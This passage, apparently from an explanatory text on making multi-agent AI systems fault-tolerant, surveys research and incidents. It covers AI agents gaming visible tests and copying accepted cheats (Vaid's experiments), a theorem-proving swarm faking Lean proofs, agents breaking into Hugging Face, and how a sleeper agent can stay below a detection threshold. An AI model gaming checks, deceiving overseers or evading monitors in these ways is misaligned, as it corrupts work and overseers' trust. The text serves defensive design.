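The researchers varied the settings in separate simulations. Detection took 6.1 rounds when they averaged over three tasks, compared with 48 rounds when they averaged over twenty. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 cut detection time to 7.3 rounds but led to a false quarantine rate of 13.2 percent. Thresholds of 0.55 or more produced no false quarantines, but detection took up to 15.7 rounds.

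Kumal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test deviants that know the threshold and stay below it. The scoring formula suggests that staying below it would be easy. If a corrupted task gets the worst possible score of 1 and a clean one scores close to 0, a deviant that corrupts exactly three of every five tasks averages about 0.6, so DART never quarantines it. The 60 percent deviant in the test presumably sometimes corrupted four or five tasks out of five.

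A longer window wouldn't solve this, because the deviant could still corrupt 12 tasks out of 20. A threshold of 0.35 would limit it to one task in five, but would cause many more false quarantines. DART limits the harm by checking each output before other agents use it, but this protection doesn't depend on the deviant's record.

Li and colleagues designed DynaTrust specifically for sleeper agents. A fast check lets clearly harmless instructions through, and a jury of trusted agents votes on the rest. An unsafe verdict lowers the sender's score much more than a safe one raises it. If the score falls below 0.3, the system isolates the agent and replaces it with a copy that keeps its role but not its memory.

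Across four agent frameworks and five language models, DynaTrust blocked 92.4 percent of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.2 percent of harmless tasks. A stricter system that isolated agents after one failed check blocked 94.8 percent but wrongly flagged 15.3 percent. The stricter system also cut the group's success rate on ordinary tasks from 85.4 to 66.5 percent, while DynaTrust kept it at 84.9. Without its record of past conduct, DynaTrust blocked roughly 5 to 21 percentage points fewer attacks, depending on the framework and model, and raised more false alarms.

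Tolerating occasional failures also gives a sleeper agent more time to attack. In one trial of 100 turns, including 20 attacks, DynaTrust did not isolate the deviant until turn 69, though the jury could block individual attacks before then. The replacement agent behaved well, but a copy of the same model would keep any fault that came from its training.

As with the Beta score, a long record still protects a deviant. If a bad outcome counts ten times as much as a good one, an agent with 20 good outcomes falls below a score of 0.3 on its fifth bad one, while an agent with 1,000 good outcomes does so only on its 234th. The heavy penalty therefore works much more slowly against a patient sleeper agent than against a newcomer, unless the system also discounts old outcomes.

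### What a good record is worth to a deviant

A record can also deter an agent from deviating in the first place. Suppose being trusted is worth 1 to F for each hour of future work, and the work has a 99 percent chance of continuing after each hour. F's reputation then has an expected value of 0.99/0.01, or 99. If one lie would certainly end that trust, F would lose more than it gained by telling a lie worth 10. F's future income works like the deposit in the deterrence condition, except that nobody has to collect it in advance.

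This restraint depends on F being patient. If F expects a 50 percent chance of more work after each hour, its reputation is worth only 1. F must also care about future work, and the experiments with penalties gave little evidence that language models reliably do.

A reputation worth 99, like a deposit, won't deter even a patient F from lying on the night of heavy rain, when the lie is worth 1,000. A hundred honest reports on quiet nights are poor evidence of what F will do on that night, because a patient deviant would have reported honestly on the quiet nights too.

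The same problem arises when the work is about to end. If F knows that its owner will replace it in five hours, its good name is worth at most 5, so F benefits from a lie that gains it 10. The problem can also spread to earlier hours. If nobody will trust F in the final hour, F has less to lose in the hour before, so nobody should trust it then either. If the same reasoning applies to every earlier hour, nobody should trust F even in the first.

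Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that a little uncertainty can prevent this. If the others think F might be an agent that always behaves well, F gains by imitating one, and in a long relationship it may do so until near the end. A record can therefore restrain a deviant for a long time and then suddenly stop doing so.

A group can respond by keeping the end date secret or by holding a deposit until some time after the last task. On a stormy night, the operator can also use the median of all seven estimates, however good F's record is.

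Reputations may also fade when others can observe an agent's conduct only imperfectly. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) models a long-lived player whose actions other players see only through noisy signals. The other players don't know whether this player is committed to a certain way of behaving or acts that way only when it benefits from doing so.

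Suppose honest work at the reservoir gives a bad result 5 percent of the time by chance. Once F has a long good record, one more bad result hardly changes anyone's opinion, so F can cheat occasionally with little harm to its reputation. If it cheats often enough to raise its failure rate to 7 percent, the difference is hard to see at first. After about 1,070 hourly reports, or six weeks, the excess failures amount to three times the variation the group would expect by chance, and the others can tell that F is not working honestly.

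Cripps and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, a player cannot keep up such a false reputation forever if monitoring is noisy. With perfect monitoring, the player might keep it up, because a single lapse would expose it and it would never risk one. With noise, each lapse does little damage to the reputation, so the player risks some, and they accumulate until the others learn the truth. The result concerns the very long run, so a reputation may still restrain F for a long time.

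A player's reputation can therefore be permanent only if something keeps renewing the others' doubts about that player. This may happen more readily with language-model agents than with people or companies, because an owner can replace an agent's model at any time. If the group gives more weight to recent work for that reason, F has to keep earning its good reputation.

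## When many agents deviate together

The designer of the reservoir group chose f = 2 at the start, but the number of deviants can grow. Separate faults build up, a single flaw can affect several agents at once, and agents can copy one another.

### Faults that accumulate

Suppose all seven agents start out correct, and each turns deviant at a rate of 0.02 a week, independently of the others. The first deviant appears after 1/(7 × 0.02) weeks on average, or about seven. Six correct agents remain, so the second takes about eight more weeks, and the third about ten more. After about 25 weeks, the group has three deviants, and masking with f = 2 fails.

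Adding agents doesn't help, because a larger group tolerates more deviants but also has more members that can go wrong. A group of ten can tolerate three deviants, and the fourth appears after about 24 weeks. A group of 100 can tolerate 33, and the 34th appears after about 21 weeks.

Repair is far more effective. If somebody finds each deviant and restores it from a clean copy in an average of one week, it takes about 28 years before three of the seven agents are deviant at the same time. With an average of four weeks, it takes about three years. But somebody has to know which agents to repair, and masking does not reveal this.

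### Copies of one model

Those figures assume that agents fail independently. If all seven run the same language model, they may share its flaws. Suppose the risk of 0.02 a week comes entirely from hidden instructions in documents that all seven agents read, and any instruction that fools one agent fools them all. The group would last 50 weeks on average instead of 25, but it would then go from no deviants to seven in one step. Neither repairing agents within a week nor raising f would delay this.

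Shared mistakes also weaken votes among honest agents. The seven honest agents in the earlier example, each right 80 percent of the time, reached 97 percent accuracy as a group because their errors were independent. Suppose instead that on half of all questions they all give the same answer, which is right 80 percent of the time, and on the other half they err independently. The vote is then right only 88 percent of the time, and adding more agents like them could not raise it above 90 percent.

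Castro and Liskov's advice to give each agent different software applies here too. Using several models helps to the extent that they don't share flaws.

### Cheating that spreads

Agents can also learn from one another to deviate. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions were not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An honest agent therefore failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent passed it, for example by recognising the test's input and returning the expected wrong answer.

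In teams, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' code from the previous round. An automatic check labelled code that passed the visible tests as accepted and everything else as rejected. These are the results for gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments. The last column applies each share to a group of seven whose members decide independently:

| Situation | Agents that cheated | Chance that more than two of seven cheat |
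|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% | 1% |
| In a team, with the record still empty | 33% | about 40% |
| In a team, after seeing an accepted cheat | 94% | almost 100% |

The difference between the first two rows came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when team members did not receive it, only 4 of 68 did. One line read by every copy of a model can take a group past its fault bound before any agent has imitated another.

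Other models also copied cheats, though not to the same extent. A single accepted cheat in the record raised cheating from 9 to 86 percent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A mixed team might therefore have kept some honest members, but Vaid cautions that the models' ranking may depend on the setting.

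Rejecting a cheat gave little protection. In experiments that changed only the cheat's label, most agents still copied a cheat marked as rejected. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34 percent) that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. About the same share cheated in teams that had not yet seen any cheat, so the effect of the rejected code is unclear, and the experiments that changed only the label are better evidence.

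Punishing the cheat's author also had a limited effect. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the author had been penalized. This adds to the evidence that penalties don't reliably deter language models.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, and they often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. A cheat also shows them a method that works where every honest program fails, which would explain why they copied rejected cheats as well.

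The second explanation is a problem for accountable logs, which expose a deviant by sharing evidence of what it did. That evidence is harmless to ordinary software, but a language model may learn to cheat from it. It may be safer to tell the other agents the verdict and let only the auditors read the cheat. Vaid leaves to future research whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

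Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When the record had no labels, a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule reduced the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. Once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82 percent of agents cheated despite the warning. A second warning also helped. When an unlabelled record contained one cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

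Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On one problem, cheating among the remaining agents rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds, but reached only 12 percent when the honest agents posted warnings. Overall, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. On another problem, only the planted agent cheated in 3,055 submissions, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

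Deviance that spreads between neighbours is a particular problem for methods such as W-MSR, which assume that each agent has at most F deviant neighbours. If deviants recruit their neighbours, some agents may have more than F while most of the network is still honest.

The habit of cheating mostly stayed with the agent that had acquired it. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Restarting an agent may stop this kind of deviation, even though the new copy runs the same model, as long as the new copy doesn't read the same record.

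Cheating has also spread outside experiments designed to study it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a swarm trying to prove theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One agent discovered that it could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols, without changing the text of the statement. The platform automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library. Agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent proofs there, and the swarm soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

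Such incidents don't show how strongly agents influence one another. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 shared exploits on a message board, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that joined in may have needed little persuasion. Vaid's experiments with planted records avoid this problem, because the researcher controlled which agents saw a cheat.

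### What exclusion does to the fault bound

Removing deviants seems the obvious response to a growing number of them, but it also makes the group smaller, and a smaller group tolerates fewer deviants. Here is what happens to the seven agents when two are deviant, given that masking needs 3f + 1 agents:

| Action | Agents left | Deviants left | Deviants it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 2 | 2 |
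| Remove one deviant | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove both deviants | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove one honest agent | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Remove two honest agents | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Replace both deviants with correct agents | 7 | 0 | 2 |

Removing one deviant doesn't immediately help the group, which is at the limit of what it can tolerate both before and after. Removing both lets it tolerate one more deviant. Removing one honest agent by mistake puts the group past its limit, and removing two leaves two deviants among five agents.

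Exclusion helps over a longer period. If the seven agents turn deviant at the rate assumed earlier and the others remove each one at once, the group can tolerate four deviants in succession instead of two. It then fails after about 55 weeks, when the fifth appears, instead of after about 25. The agents also have to lower the number of votes they require as the group shrinks, because if five agents still needed five votes, any one of them could block every decision.

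Replacing deviant agents is better than removing them if correct agents are available. A new copy of the same model would restore the number of agents but not the independence that masking relies on.

A group also needs reliable evidence before it excludes a member. In Vaid's teams, the automatic check accepted the cheating programs and rejected every honest one. A group that removed members whose work failed the check would have expelled its honest agents and kept those that cheated.

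### Identifying the culprits after a failure

Suppose E joins F and G, so the reservoir group has three deviants, one more than it can tolerate. The three vote with A and B to open the sluice, and with C and D to keep it shut. Each proposal gets the five votes it needs, so the group makes two contradictory decisions.

*BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) examines what a group can prove after such a failure. If both decisions belong to the same attempt, the signed votes are enough to prove guilt. The two quorums share at least three signers, an overlap that also protects the group when only two agents deviate. A correct agent votes only once per attempt, so every agent that signed for both decisions is guilty.

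It is harder when the decisions come from different attempts, because correct agents may sometimes change their votes. In PBFT, an agent that has signed a final vote for a value is *locked* on it. It must keep supporting that value unless a later leader shows that five agents are not locked on it. The deviants can exploit this as follows:

1. In the first attempt, A, B, E, F and G sign final votes to open the sluice. The messages that would tell C and D about this are late.
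2. The next leader asks which value each agent is locked on. C and D truthfully report that they are not locked on opening. E, F and G falsely report the same.
3. With these five reports, the leader can propose keeping the sluice shut, and correct agents may now vote for it. The group makes its second decision.
4. An investigator compares the signers of the five reports with those of the five final votes. E, F and G signed both, which no correct agent could have done.

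The investigator needs only one honest agent that kept the leader's proposal, since the proposal contains the five reports. With seven agents, the method proves at least three guilty whenever three or four deviants cause a contradiction. Five deviants could form a quorum by themselves, and PBFT then does not guarantee proof against any of them.

Small details of a protocol can destroy this evidence without making the protocol less safe in normal use. One version of PBFT authenticates votes with codes made from a secret that the sender and recipient share. Such a code convinces only the recipient, because the recipient could also have made it. Sheng and colleagues prove that an investigator cannot identify any culprit in this version, even with the messages of every honest agent.

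In HotStuff, a later protocol that sends fewer messages, including one extra number in each vote lets the group prove the guilt of three agents out of seven instead of only one. The number identifies the earlier attempt that the voter relied on.

Protocols for synchronous networks can work with a bare majority of honest agents, but they provide less evidence of who deviated. With seven agents, two sets of four votes may have only one signer in common, and Sheng and colleagues show that no such protocol can guarantee proof against more than one culprit.

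### Removing the culprits and starting again

Once the honest agents have proof against the culprits, they must still agree on whom to remove and which decisions to keep before the group can recover. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's recovery procedure lets them agree on both, and it can be added to any protocol that yields proofs of guilt after a contradiction.

In a group of 90 agents, masking alone can handle 29 deviants. If 49 agents are deviant and they cause a contradiction, the signed votes prove the guilt of at least a third of the group, or 30 agents. Removing them leaves 60 agents, of which at most 19 are deviant. Masking can handle 19 deviants in a group of 60, so they cannot cause a second contradiction.

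With 50 deviants, 20 could be among the 60 agents left, which is enough for a second contradiction. The threshold is therefore 50 out of 90, or five ninths, which is the third that the group removes plus a third of the remaining two thirds. A second contradiction exposes at least 20 more agents. Even if the group started with 59 deviants, at most 9 would then remain among 40 agents, too few for a third contradiction.

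This method works only if fewer than two thirds of the agents are deviant, because the agents that remain after the first removal decide on the recovery by majority vote. If 59 of 90 agents are deviant, at most 29 of the 60 remaining agents are deviant. If 60 are deviant, as many as 30 could remain, enough to block the vote.

In the reservoir group, four colluding agents could cause one contradiction. The others could then remove at least three of them. If they removed only three, the remaining four agents could tolerate the one colluder still among them. This doesn't risk removing honest agents, because removal requires proof of guilt.

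The recovery works as follows:

1. An agent that sees a contradiction stops work and sends everyone a signed copy of its record of decisions.
2. A leader proposes which provably guilty agents to remove and which decisions to keep. It must keep the longest opening part of the record that more than half of the remaining agents have in common.
3. The remaining agents vote. If the leader is deviant and the vote fails, another leader tries.
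4. The smaller group restarts from the agreed record and reconsiders any requests that are no longer in it.

To undo only recent decisions, the procedure assumes a limit on message delays around the time of an attack, though this limit may be much longer than the usual delay. An agent treats a decision as *strongly final* once it has stood for twice the limit without any sign of a contradiction. That leaves time for the decision to reach everyone and for any evidence against it to come back. If the limit is an hour, the recovery can undo only decisions made in the previous two hours.

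The sluice operator could therefore wait two hours and then act on a decision that the recovery would preserve. This guarantee is stronger than PeerReview's eventual detection, but it depends on messages arriving within the limit. Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden prove that if delays have no limit, no protocol can bound how far recovery may roll back. Recovery can also be slow, because each leader's turn lasts eight times the limit, or eight hours in this example, and several deviant leaders may take their turns before one that follows the protocol.

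When nobody can reverse a decision, the group can at best compensate the victims. *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2023) gives the example of a seller who has already shipped the goods. Its payment system uses the culprits' deposits to cover honest participants' losses. This compensation can settle a double payment but can't return the water to the reservoir.

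Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli also show that the number of deviants a group can tolerate depends on what they do. Their protocols exclude agents that sign conflicting messages while the group is still making its decision. Such agents therefore do less damage than agents that block progress, for example by staying silent. The group needs

n > 3t + 2q + d,

where t is the number of agents that may do anything, q the number that only block progress, and d the number that only send conflicting messages. Seven agents can handle two that may do anything. They can also handle four deviants if two only stay silent and two only contradict themselves, since 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. The designer still has to predict which kinds of deviation to expect.

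### A majority can convict anyone

Deviants that sign nothing incriminating leave no such proof. When an agent is accused of staying silent, the verdict depends on how many agents accuse it, and a majority of deviants can make all the necessary accusations themselves. Cheng and colleagues prove that no protocol can protect honest agents from this. For example, four deviants among the seven could sign complaints that C never sent its figures, and an outsider would see the same four signatures whether or not C had sent them.

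Honest agents can be convicted even when deviants are in the minority. In one test of Vigil, the protocol that accuses selectively silent agents, 46 agents ran on a network that lost some messages, and the deviants accused every honest agent throughout. When the deviants took turns being silent, Vigil convicted no honest agents with up to 18 deviants and one with 20. When the deviants chose their turns at random, it convicted seven. In many of the attempts at a decision, a conviction required 26 accusers, so the 20 deviants needed only six honest agents to miss the victim's messages.

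The same danger exists wherever a group decides guilt by counting opinions, including votes on who caused a failure and reputation scores based on pooled ratings. It doesn't apply when the evidence is contradictory messages signed by the same agent, because even a majority can't forge that agent's signature. But such evidence doesn't help against agents that go silent, misread their gauges or give bad advice.

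### Evidence that doesn't come from the other agents

A majority that can outvote an honest agent may not be able to control what that agent observes directly. For example, a trusted monitor on the links could show whether C had sent its figures, regardless of what the four accusers claimed.

*Characterizing Trust and Resilience in Distributed Consensus for Cyberphysical Systems* (Yemini, Nedić and colleagues, 2021) studies robots that, like those described earlier, derive trust values from radio signals. Robots that rely on message content alone are sure to agree only if the deviants number less than half the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. With trust values, the honest robots can agree even when the deviants exceed that limit.

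Each robot subtracts 0.5 from every trust value it gets for a neighbour and adds up the results. It listens to the neighbour only while the total is zero or more. If honest messages average more than 0.5 and deviant ones less, the totals drift apart. After m messages, the chance of misjudging a given neighbour is at most

e^(−2c²m),

where c is the distance between the average trust value and 0.5.

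Suppose honest messages average 0.7 and deviant ones 0.3, so c is 0.2. The chance of misjudging a neighbour is then at most 1.8 percent after 50 messages and 0.03 percent after 100. With averages of 0.55 and 0.45, it takes about 1,000 messages to bring the chance below 1 percent.

This works even when most robots are deviant because each robot judges each neighbour separately. Having more deviants increases the chance that at least one escapes notice, but a little more evidence makes up for it. With averages of 0.7 and 0.3, about nine extra messages per neighbour make up for doubling the number of deviants.

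The method requires that honest agents can reach one another without going through deviants, and that trust values are independent from one message to the next and informative on average. If a faulty radio causes the trust values for C's messages to average 0.45, the other agents will become more and more certain that C is a deviant.

To limit the harm that deviants do before the others identify them, Yemini and colleagues have the robots collect trust values for a while before they use any of the figures they receive. The likely error shrinks exponentially as this waiting period gets longer, but the designer must choose its length in advance.

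*The Role of Confidence for Trust-based Resilient Consensus* (Ballotta and Yemini, 2024) replaces the waiting period with a gradual change. Each agent combines its own starting value with the average of the values it trusts, including its own current one, and gives its starting value less weight over time. For example, the starting value might have a weight of 90 percent at first, 33 percent after ten rounds and less than 1 percent after fifty. This limits how far an agent is misled if it misjudges a neighbour early on. Ballotta and Yemini find that the weight should fall about as fast as agents learn whom to trust.

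Language-model agents usually have no radio signal to examine, but other evidence can serve the same purpose. Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Code written to cheat the visible tests would probably fail the hidden ones, however many agents had copied it. Other evidence that doesn't depend on what the other agents say includes test questions with known answers, like those Abedini and colleagues used to set trust weights, and records kept by the agents' tools.

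A judge that runs the same model as the agents is a poor source of such evidence. If it overlooks a mistake once, it is likely to overlook it every time, so a hundred of its verdicts may provide little more information than one. If it rates deviant work above 0.5 on average, each further verdict makes the group more confident in the wrong agents.
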